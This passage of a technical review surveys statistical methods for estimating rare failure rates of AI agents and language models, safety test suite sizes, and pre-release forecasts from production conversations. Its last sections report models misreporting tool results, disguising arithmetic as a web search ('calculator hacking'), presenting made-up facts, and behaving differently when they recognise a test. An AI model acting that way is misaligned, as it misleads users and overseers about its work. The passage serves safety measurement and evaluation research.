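| Runs to estimate the error rate, ordinary testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the error rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure (34-fold against about 3,100-fold for the human figure). A search has to find only one failure, whereas an estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total.

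The researchers also compared 50 checkpoints from the training of the human figure. In ordinary tests, 36 of them never failed, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. The predictor let the researchers choose one that was more than three times as reliable. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice.

The approach works only if weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. In the flip-flop experiments, longer training reduced sparse errors but increased dense ones, so a predictor trained on early checkpoints might direct too many tests to sparse sequences and too few to dense ones.

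### When the search misses a failure region

Suppose that, in the earlier template with value A, the failures outside A all come from one small group that makes up one input in 5,000. The model fails on every input in the group, so the true error rate is 0.00081 + 0.0002 = 0.00101. Suppose also that the search never found this group, and that its final proposal takes 10% of its draws from the ordinary distribution and the rest only from inputs with value A.

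A final test of 10,000 inputs contains 0.2 inputs from the missed group on average, and 82% of the time it contains none. In that case, the test has about 147 failures, all with value A, and gives an error rate of about 0.00081, with a 95% interval from 0.00068 to 0.00094 that excludes the true rate. The results show no sign of a problem, since 147 failures would normally be enough.

The method is still unbiased, because the frequent low estimates and occasional high ones average to the true rate over many repetitions. When an input from the missed group does turn up, it has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate by 0.001, to nearly twice the true rate. But a tester usually runs the test only once, and is more likely to get a low estimate than a high one.

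Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that this can happen with any general-purpose method, including cross-entropy, when the tester doesn't know how the system works. They prove it for a case with two failure regions and a proposal aimed at only one. Their earlier paper, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), explains that the samples all land near the region the proposal covers, so the results look the same as if the other region did not exist. How much this matters depends on the size of the missed region. In a numerical example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), a test of 1,000 draws almost always misses one region and gives an estimate 46% too low. The paper describes this as arguably acceptable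 because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude.

### Checks on the search, and what they can miss

The most common check is the effective sample size of the weighted draws:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same, and falls towards one if a single weight dominates. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its derivation involves so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as an approximation. A more basic flaw, for missed regions, is that it uses only the inputs the tester drew. In the example above, all 147 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 147, the highest possible. Over all 10,000 draws it is about 1,050, but it would be the same if the model answered the missed group correctly, because the formula doesn't use the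 model's answers.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, shows the same flaw for neural samplers, networks trained to draw from a given distribution. The test distribution had eight separate clusters, and a sampler that reproduced only one of them had an effective sample size of about 99% of the maximum while missing 87% of the probability. A sampler that covers part of a distribution well gets a higher effective sample size than one that covers all of it roughly.

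Ordinary draws are a better check because they don't depend on the search. If 10% of 10,000 draws are ordinary and none of these 1,000 fails outside the known region, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.003, on the contribution of all the failures the search missed. That is almost four times the estimate itself. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 would take 30,000 ordinary draws, as many as without a search, so the search reduces the number of draws needed only for measuring the failures it has found.

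Uesato and colleagues suggest running a full ordinary test alongside the guided one. The tester uses the ordinary test's estimate if that test finds at least several failures, and the guided test's estimate otherwise. This at most doubles the amount of testing needed for an ordinary test alone. But the tester relies on the guided estimate only when the ordinary test has found too few failures to check it. Their other precaution is a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to conditions unlike any in its training data, so that the guided test doesn't undersample them.

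The tester can also repeat the search from different starting points. If each restart has probability α of reaching a region, all R restarts miss it with probability (1-α)^R. If α is 1%, 32 restarts have a 72% chance of missing the region, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 restarts. The formula doesn't include the region's share of the error rate, so a region that causes most of the failures can be hard to reach.

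To judge whether a search has had enough restarts, Xu tested comparing what all of them found with what the first quarter found. In one test, the first 8 restarts and the full 32 found the same four of the eight clusters, so the search looked complete, but the estimate of the missing probability was off by 0.29. After Xu added further criteria, the check approved 16 of 60 cases, of which 15 were accurate to within 0.01. Xu also proves that no finite number of queries can rule out an unseen region. Testers of error rates are better placed than users of neural samplers, because they can usually draw ordinary inputs from the real distribution and so at least get a statistical limit on what they have missed.

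Restarts help most when they differ from one another. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) recommends widely spread starting points for finding separate peaks of a distribution. The cross-entropy method starts from the same uniform probabilities each time, so new random seeds tend to lead it back to the same large regions. In the template example, the tester could instead run a second search that excludes value A, then add the two contributions to get the overall rate. The missed group makes up about one in 4,750 of the remaining inputs, so a first round of 10,000 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one input from it.

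Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the error rate instead of the error rate itself. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimate the probability that an input falls inside it. A poor classifier encloses too large a region, which makes the bound higher but still valid. The guarantee that no failure lies outside the boundary requires failures to be monotone, meaning that if an input fails, every more extreme input fails too. This may be reasonable for a car braking for an obstacle at ever shorter distances. It doesn't fit the math templates, where gpt-oss has trouble with 2/7 but is generally reliable with other fractions.

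## Estimating the chance of a rare output

When a model samples its answers, a tester may want to know how likely its output for a fixed prompt is to have some property, such as being toxic. This probability differs from an error rate over inputs because some or all of the randomness comes from sampling the output. If a harmful output has probability 10^-6 and users send the prompt a million times a day, it will appear about once a day.

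For one specific text, the tester can calculate the probability exactly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A property like toxicity covers too many texts for that, so the tester has to sample. For a probability of 10^-9, plain sampling would take 100 billion outputs to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. It requires a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < ... < L_K, the last of which is the event itself. A sample that reaches one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

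P(event) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × ... × P(L_K given L_(K-1))

Five levels, each passed with probability 0.1, give 10^-5. With 1,000 samples, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 samples, score them, and set L₁ at the score that the best 100 reach.
2. Delete the other 900 and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 samples again.
3. Make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes it below L₁. The rule for making changes must preserve the original distribution above L₁, so that the copies become new samples from it.
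4. Score the samples, set the next threshold at the score that the best 100 reach, and repeat from step 2.
5. When the threshold reaches the event, multiply the fractions that passed each level.

If the samples at each level are independent, each fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The five variances add up to 0.045, which gives the estimate a relative standard error of 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same precision. If step 3 makes 20 changes to each copy in each of four rounds, splitting needs 81,000 evaluations.

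The tester observes only the fraction that passes each level and assumes that the changes in step 3 make the copies independent. If there are too few changes, most of the final samples descend from a small number of early ones, and the estimate varies widely between runs.

The method also depends on how well the score tracks progress toward the event. Suppose the event has a second, equally likely route that skips the intermediate levels, so that a sample with an ordinary score jumps straight to the event. The first 1,000 samples would include such a jump in only 1% of runs. The other 99% of runs would give similar estimates, about half the true probability, unless a later change to a sample happened to find the second route.

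### Weighted ensemble sampling

With generated text, the tester can split partial outputs instead. Step 3 is then unnecessary, because two copies of the same opening soon become different when the model continues each with new random tokens. Weighted ensemble sampling, a method from protein simulations, splits samples without deleting every unpromising one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models.

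Suppose the model starts 100 outputs, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the tester divides them into two groups, with 96 that look ordinary and 4 that look promising. Each group then gets half of the budget:

| Group | Outputs before | Total weight | Outputs after | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 0.96 | 50 | 0.0192 |
| Promising | 4 | 0.04 | 50 | 0.0008 |

The tester draws the new outputs as copies from the same group, in proportion to weight. The model continues all 100, and the tester regroups them at later checkpoints. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that have the property. If 5 promising outputs and no ordinary ones have it, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004. At that rate, plain sampling of 100 outputs would find 0.4 such outputs on average.

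The weights keep the estimate correct on average. In a group with total weight W and n new places, a partial output with weight w gets n × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n. The total weight of its copies therefore averages w, its original weight. This holds for any way of forming the groups, but poor groups make the estimate vary more between runs. The best groups contain partial outputs with similar chances of ending in the event.

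Liu, Didier and colleagues first grouped partial outputs with similar internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing the text. At a later checkpoint, they switched to grouping by the score that defines the event, such as a toxicity rating. They didn't start with the score because early in an output there may be nothing toxic to rate yet.

The researchers first tested the method on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million weights trained on children's stories. They compared it with Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, which both learn a proposal distribution over outputs. Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples, and they repeated each test many times with different seeds. For one story opening, a plain sample of 1,048,576 outputs gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10^-5.

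| Method | Mean estimate (× 10^-5) | Error of the mean | Standard deviation between runs (× 10^-5) | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 10.5% | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 34.7% | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 49.7% | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 72.8% | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 4.2% | 2.00 | 2.9% |

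The errors of the mean are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The reference comes from only 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. The weighted ensemble is correct on average however the groups are chosen, even at random, so the errors of 50% and 73% must come from chance or from error in the reference.

The spread between runs is more informative. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10^-5. The best weighted ensemble had about the same variance as plain sampling with twice as many samples, while grouping by score alone and both baselines had higher variance than plain sampling with the same budget. A single run of the best ensemble still had a standard deviation of about 160% of the probability it was estimating.

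The second test gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of attempts to get around a model's safety training. Each method used 1,024 samples in each of five runs. For three categories of request to the Llama model, the reference probabilities were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The weighted ensemble's mean estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for LMTailRisk and 54%, 79% and 100% for Twisted SMC.

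These events are not very rare, though. Five plain runs with the same budget would have combined standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so the results don't show an advantage over plain sampling.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after the test. On another story opening, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the event's probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029, and recalculated the estimates from the same samples. The two baselines' errors rose from 3% and 8% to about 60%, because their proposals had concentrated on the original event and undersampled the milder outputs that now counted. The weighted ensembles' errors were between 1% and 14%.

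A poor grouping shows up as disagreement between runs. With random groups, 91% of runs gave zero, and a few gave estimates far above the true probability. A tester who did only one run would probably get zero and have no sign that the grouping was poor.

### Sampling from tilted distributions

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took a different approach, which deliberately makes extreme outputs more common. They used TinyStories-8M, a smaller model of the same family, and asked it to continue one 16-token story opening by 100 tokens. One of the two quantities they studied was a readability index, which is high for text that is difficult to read:

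index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) - 21.43

A model trained on children's stories should rarely produce a high value. The other quantity was the log-probability of the continuation.

The researchers sampled from *tilted* distributions, which multiply each text's probability by e^(bφ), where φ is the text's index and b sets the tilt's strength. With b = 1, if one text scores 10 points higher than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. To sample from each distribution, the program cuts the current text at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. If the index rises, the program keeps the new ending. If the index falls by d points, it keeps the new ending with probability e^(-bd), which is 14% when d = 2 and b = 1.

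They used ten tilts in each direction, increasing the strength in steps, and also included 200,000 ordinary outputs. Each tilted sample contains some texts too often, by a factor that is known except for one constant per tilt. Because samples from neighboring tilts overlap, a method from chemistry called MBAR can find the constants that make the samples consistent, then combine the samples into one estimate for the original model.

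For comparison, they drew 4.2 million ordinary outputs, using about as many generated tokens as the tilted sampling, roughly 400 million. The tilted samples gave estimates for probabilities orders of magnitude below anything in the ordinary sample, with much narrower intervals in the tails. The tilted samples also included examples of the rare texts. Many of those with a very high index repeated a syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability.

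The tester observes the tilted texts and assumes that each series of edits has visited all the important kinds of text in its distribution. To check this assumption, Dorman and colleagues compared independent series and discarded the tilts where the series disagreed. They also compared estimates from the first half of each series with estimates from the whole series. In the far tails, some estimates changed by nearly their whole value, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. Neither check would reveal a kind of text that every series had missed.

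The method also needs a quantity that changes gradually. If almost all texts score zero for harm, tilting gives the search no direction, and the tester has to find a smoother measure closely related to harm.

### Estimates from internal activations

The methods so far must generate at least one example of the event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for estimators that can work without one. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

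In their experiments, the model received random tokens, such as fragments of computer code, and always chose its highest-scoring next token, so only the input was random. They estimated how often the model chose a particular target token. They tested Transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, with up to 256 target tokens for each combination. The true probabilities were between 10^-9 and 10^-5, according to a reference sample of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimator was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) model calls.

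The simplest estimator, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest score from the target's score on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these differences and calculates the chance of a difference of at least zero, which would mean the target has the highest score. If the average difference is -10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above the average, so the estimated chance is 2.9 × 10^-7.

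The result depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has heavier tails and, with the same mean and standard deviation, would give 0.00066, about 2,300 times as much. An error in the assumed shape is hard to detect from a sample that contains nothing near the event.

A second estimator, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's last activations before the model scores the tokens. It splits the activations for each input into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target.

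For example, suppose the target needs an unusual value in both parts, each with probability 0.0001. About 6.6 of the real samples have an unusual first part and about 6.6 have an unusual second part, but almost certainly none has both. The artificial samples include about 43 such combinations, which gives an estimate of 43/4.3 billion = 10^-8. The estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. If an unusual first part came with an unusual second part half the time, the true probability would be 0.00005, or 5,000 times the estimate.

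Wu and Hilton found evidence that QLD's independence assumption was poor. With far more samples than the normal budget, QLD improved but then levelled off, still behind the methods that search for inputs. More samples would have removed random error, so the remaining error had to come from the assumption. A tester could also check QLD on more common tokens, whose probabilities plain sampling can measure, although the parts QLD treats as independent may be less so in the far tail.

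The two search methods, which use importance sampling, did best overall. On the four-layer model, their average losses were 1.48 and 1.92, compared with 2.16 for QLD, 2.48 for the normal distribution and 2.62 for using the best single constant for every token. But before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities of other tokens. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero with a small positive number. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make it.

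### Scoring estimates of rare probabilities

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment, which required a different score. Ordinary squared error is a poor choice because it hardly penalizes giving a rare event a probability of zero. If the true probability is 10^-7, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^-14, while an estimate of 10^-6 has a squared error 81 times as large. The rarest tokens also add almost nothing to an average over many tokens, because a tenfold overestimate has 100 million times as much squared error when the true probability is 10^-5 as when it is 10^-9.

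Squaring the difference between the logarithms fixes both problems but is undefined for an estimate of zero. It also gives a tester a reason to misreport. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9. The expected probability is about 5 × 10^-6, but reporting 10^-7 gives the best expected score. Under a *proper* scoring rule, a tester gets the best expected score by honestly reporting the expected probability.

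Wu and Hilton used a proper rule, the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is q/p - ln(q/p) - 1. It is also undefined at zero, and it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu generalize it to

loss = q^(α-2) × ∫ (from q to p) (t-q) / (t+ε)^α dt

The factor in front makes equal relative errors count almost equally at all probabilities, and the small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The rule also allows extra weight for the rarest events. The tester chooses α according to how harmful overestimates and underestimates are. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, while α = 1.5 gives the same loss, 2√m + 2/√m - 4, whether the estimate is m times too high or m times too low.

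| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, if the true probability is 10^-7 | 8.1 × 10^-15 | 8.1 × 10^-13 | 1.0 × 10^-14 |
| Itakura-Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | Undefined |
| New loss, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Finite, depends on ε |

The penalty for an estimate of zero is partly arbitrary because it depends on ε, so the average loss of a method that often gives zero also depends heavily on ε. With the ε that the researchers used for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 for a true probability of 10^-9 and about 3,400 for 10^-5.

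They also introduced an estimator, GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. It starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs and scores each by how close the target token is to being chosen. About 40% pass each level, so an event with probability 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. Between levels, the program makes 900 random changes to each copy, guided by a distribution fitted to real activations. The average losses with α = 1.5 were:

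| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| Search, treating input tokens independently | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Search, allowing for interactions between tokens | 456 | 453 | 380 |

GA-AMLS did best when overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally, though only barely on the two-layer model. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD did best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. Its average loss on the four-layer model was 857, compared with 4,547 for GA-AMLS.

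The search methods did much worse than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, mainly because they often found no example of the rare output and so estimated its chance as zero. Part of the change also comes from correcting an error in the QLD program, which improved QLD's results.

None of these methods is accurate enough to replace a large sample. Even the lowest average loss in the table, 17.3, equals the loss from a single estimate that is off by a factor of about 110, although a few very bad estimates may dominate the average. The reference probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a probability of 10^-9 means only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs. When the researchers left out tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS also took about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds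 for QLD.

GA-AMLS assumes that the fitted distribution matches real activations far into the tails. In a check on 12 tokens from the hardest input distribution, fitting a normal distribution made 11 of the 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low. The heavier-tailed distribution that the researchers normally use made only one estimate that low.

Repeated runs don't reveal this problem. When the researchers ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 tokens, the five estimates for a token were usually close together, even when all were far from the true probability. Comparing estimates from several plausible distributions is a better check, because large differences between them mean that the estimate depends on the choice of distribution. The sampler may also reach activations that no real input can produce.

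### Extrapolating from the highest observed risks

A developer may need to know the chance of a rare output on prompts that nobody has tested yet, so both the input and the output are random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) addresses this problem with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The forecast starts with the *elicitation probability* of each test query, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. The methods described earlier could estimate the probabilities that are too small to measure by plain sampling. The tester converts each elicitation probability p to a score, -ln(-ln p), which rises with p. The forecast assumes that, for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score increases. The tester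 fits a line to the highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% therefore multiplies -ln p by two-thirds. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of queries does the same:

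| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

If the model answered each of 1,000 test queries once, all the answers would almost certainly be harmless. But on the riskiest of a million queries, it would produce the behavior about one time in 15. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives roughly one unwanted output if the model answers each of the million queries once.

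The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the highest elicitation probability in the test had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to about 1.2%. A real fit would use more than two points, but the highest values in any sample vary a lot by chance.

Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast unwanted behaviors for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A tester can check the assumption on a smaller scale by fitting the line to 1,000 queries and comparing the forecast with the highest values among 10,000 others. If the line bends, the forecasts will be increasingly too high or too low as the number of queries grows.

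This check can't rule out a separate group of dangerous queries that is too rare to appear in either set. In Schwarzer and Niekum's hypothetical chat model, for instance, only one prompt in a hundred million triggers the failure, and the risks of ordinary prompts may not help predict it. The forecast also applies only if future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is unlikely when users are looking for prompts that trigger the failure.

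## What tests of released models and deployed systems show

Developers often treat a benchmark as solved once the best models score about 95% on it, and attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked how many of those errors are real. They gave several leading models 3,662 questions from fifteen older benchmarks on school math, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, such as a math problem that started with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

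The researchers removed 662 questions, 352 of them from a single set of 600 questions about photographs. From the other fourteen sets, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions, or about 10%, and corrected the answers to another 26. The next table shows how these changes affected the average number of errors per model on four of the sets.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors from faulty questions |
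|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 300 | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 164 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Faulty questions caused at least three-quarters of the reported errors in eight of the fourteen sets, but models made real errors in every set. On GSM8K, which many developers had stopped reporting, about half of the errors were real, and the average model got 1.9% of the sound questions wrong.

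The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The best of them, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, made 13 errors on the 2,752 text questions, or about one in 210. Vendrow and colleagues write that no model scored perfectly on most of the tasks, but their results include at least one perfect score on ten of the fifteen sets. These perfect scores are weak evidence of a low error rate, because the cleaned sets have only 100 to 274 questions each. On the smallest set, a perfect score leaves an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't reliably tell an error rate of zero from one of 1%.

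The cleaning also missed some faults. Nobody inspected the questions on which every model agreed with the answer key, so a wrong answer that all the models shared would still count as correct. Anyone who tests a newer model on the cleaned sets also has to check by hand any answers marked wrong, since some may be valid answers that the key doesn't include.

Some of the real errors belonged to groups of similar inputs on which a model failed often. After finding a reading question that several models got wrong, the researchers generated more questions like "What happened second: A or B?" Three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time. Another error came from a division problem about school buses, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A single error on a benchmark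 of a few hundred questions can therefore be the only visible sign of a tail with a high error rate.

### The size of safety test suites

Safety tests have the same problem with sample size. Kaur's audit compared the sizes of eight published test suites with the number of prompts needed to rule out a given failure rate. The table covers the five suites whose sizes the audit states, and gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate would pass each one without a failure.

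| Suite | Prompts | No failures, true rate 1% | No failures, true rate 0.1% | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Below 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the same test needs 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the suites contains. A developer who reports no failures on AdvBench can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about one in 174, but not that it is below one in 1,000.

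Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that may have an interest in the conclusion that existing tests are too small. But the calculation uses only the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, so anyone can check it. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, so a model with a 0.1% failure rate would show no failures with probability 0.999^313, or 0.731.

The audit did not measure how often any model fails, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although many share a template. If AdvBench had ten prompts per template, and failures on prompts from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

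Even a much larger suite of this kind would not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of word similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because the suites are meant to resemble attacks. As far as Kaur knows, no comparable public collection of real attacks exists, so nobody outside the companies can check how closely the suites resemble them.

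Developers' reports are often too vague for such calculations. In 2023 Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led its Claude 2 model to give a response worse than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad response, to 1.2%, if each produced five. Across nine public reports from developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests.

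### Forecasts from production conversations

A company with millions of users can run far larger tests by using their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's conversations with users.

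They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The table gives some results for that model, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | Rate for previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
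| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 categories, the observed rates ranged from about one in 310 replies to one in 45,000. A safety suite of a few hundred prompts would rarely produce even one example of the less common failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across releases. A typical forecast of 10 in 100,000 would correspond to an observed rate of about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

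However, the forecasts did not clearly improve on assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. Looking only at those categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates that change, and nobody knows before a release which ones will. Still, the simulation correctly predicted that misreporting of tool results would triple, which the previous rate could not have shown.

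The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies was 21 times too low. At that rate, even 200,000 simulated replies would contain only three or four cases, but chance can't explain the error, since the observed rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the users were the same, the simulated and observed rates should have matched. But the rates differed widely for the behaviors with the worst forecasts, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor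 of about 2.5.

The researchers registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The new predictions were therefore blind to the outcome, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. In one, they had entered a previous rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than it was.

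Outside researchers can use the same method on public conversations, with less accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, applied it to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They compared the resulting forecasts for five OpenAI models with rates from the company's own traffic. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of 11, so a forecast of one in 10,000 could correspond to an actual rate between about one in 900 and one in 110,000. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors connected with tool use and longer tasks. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges that hardly involve either.

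Other estimates from real use are less detailed. According to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*, Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. Severe cases of "reality distortion", in which users come to believe false information from the model, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. "Action distortion", in which users carry out decisions that the model has scripted for them, occurred in about one in 6,000. These rates imply about 1,150 and 250 cases, so random sampling error would be about 3% and 6% of the estimates if the conversations were independent. Possible misclassification of conversations is a much larger source of uncertainty.

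Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The more recent GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the counts, it is hard to know how much this means. If both models did the same number of tasks, equally reliable models would show a difference at least as large as 10 warnings against 20 about 10% of the time, whereas a difference of 100 against 200 would almost certainly be real.

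### What production traffic adds and lacks

Production conversations contain combinations of requests that a test designer might never think of, in roughly the proportions users send them. Models are also less likely to recognize them as a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests as evaluations.

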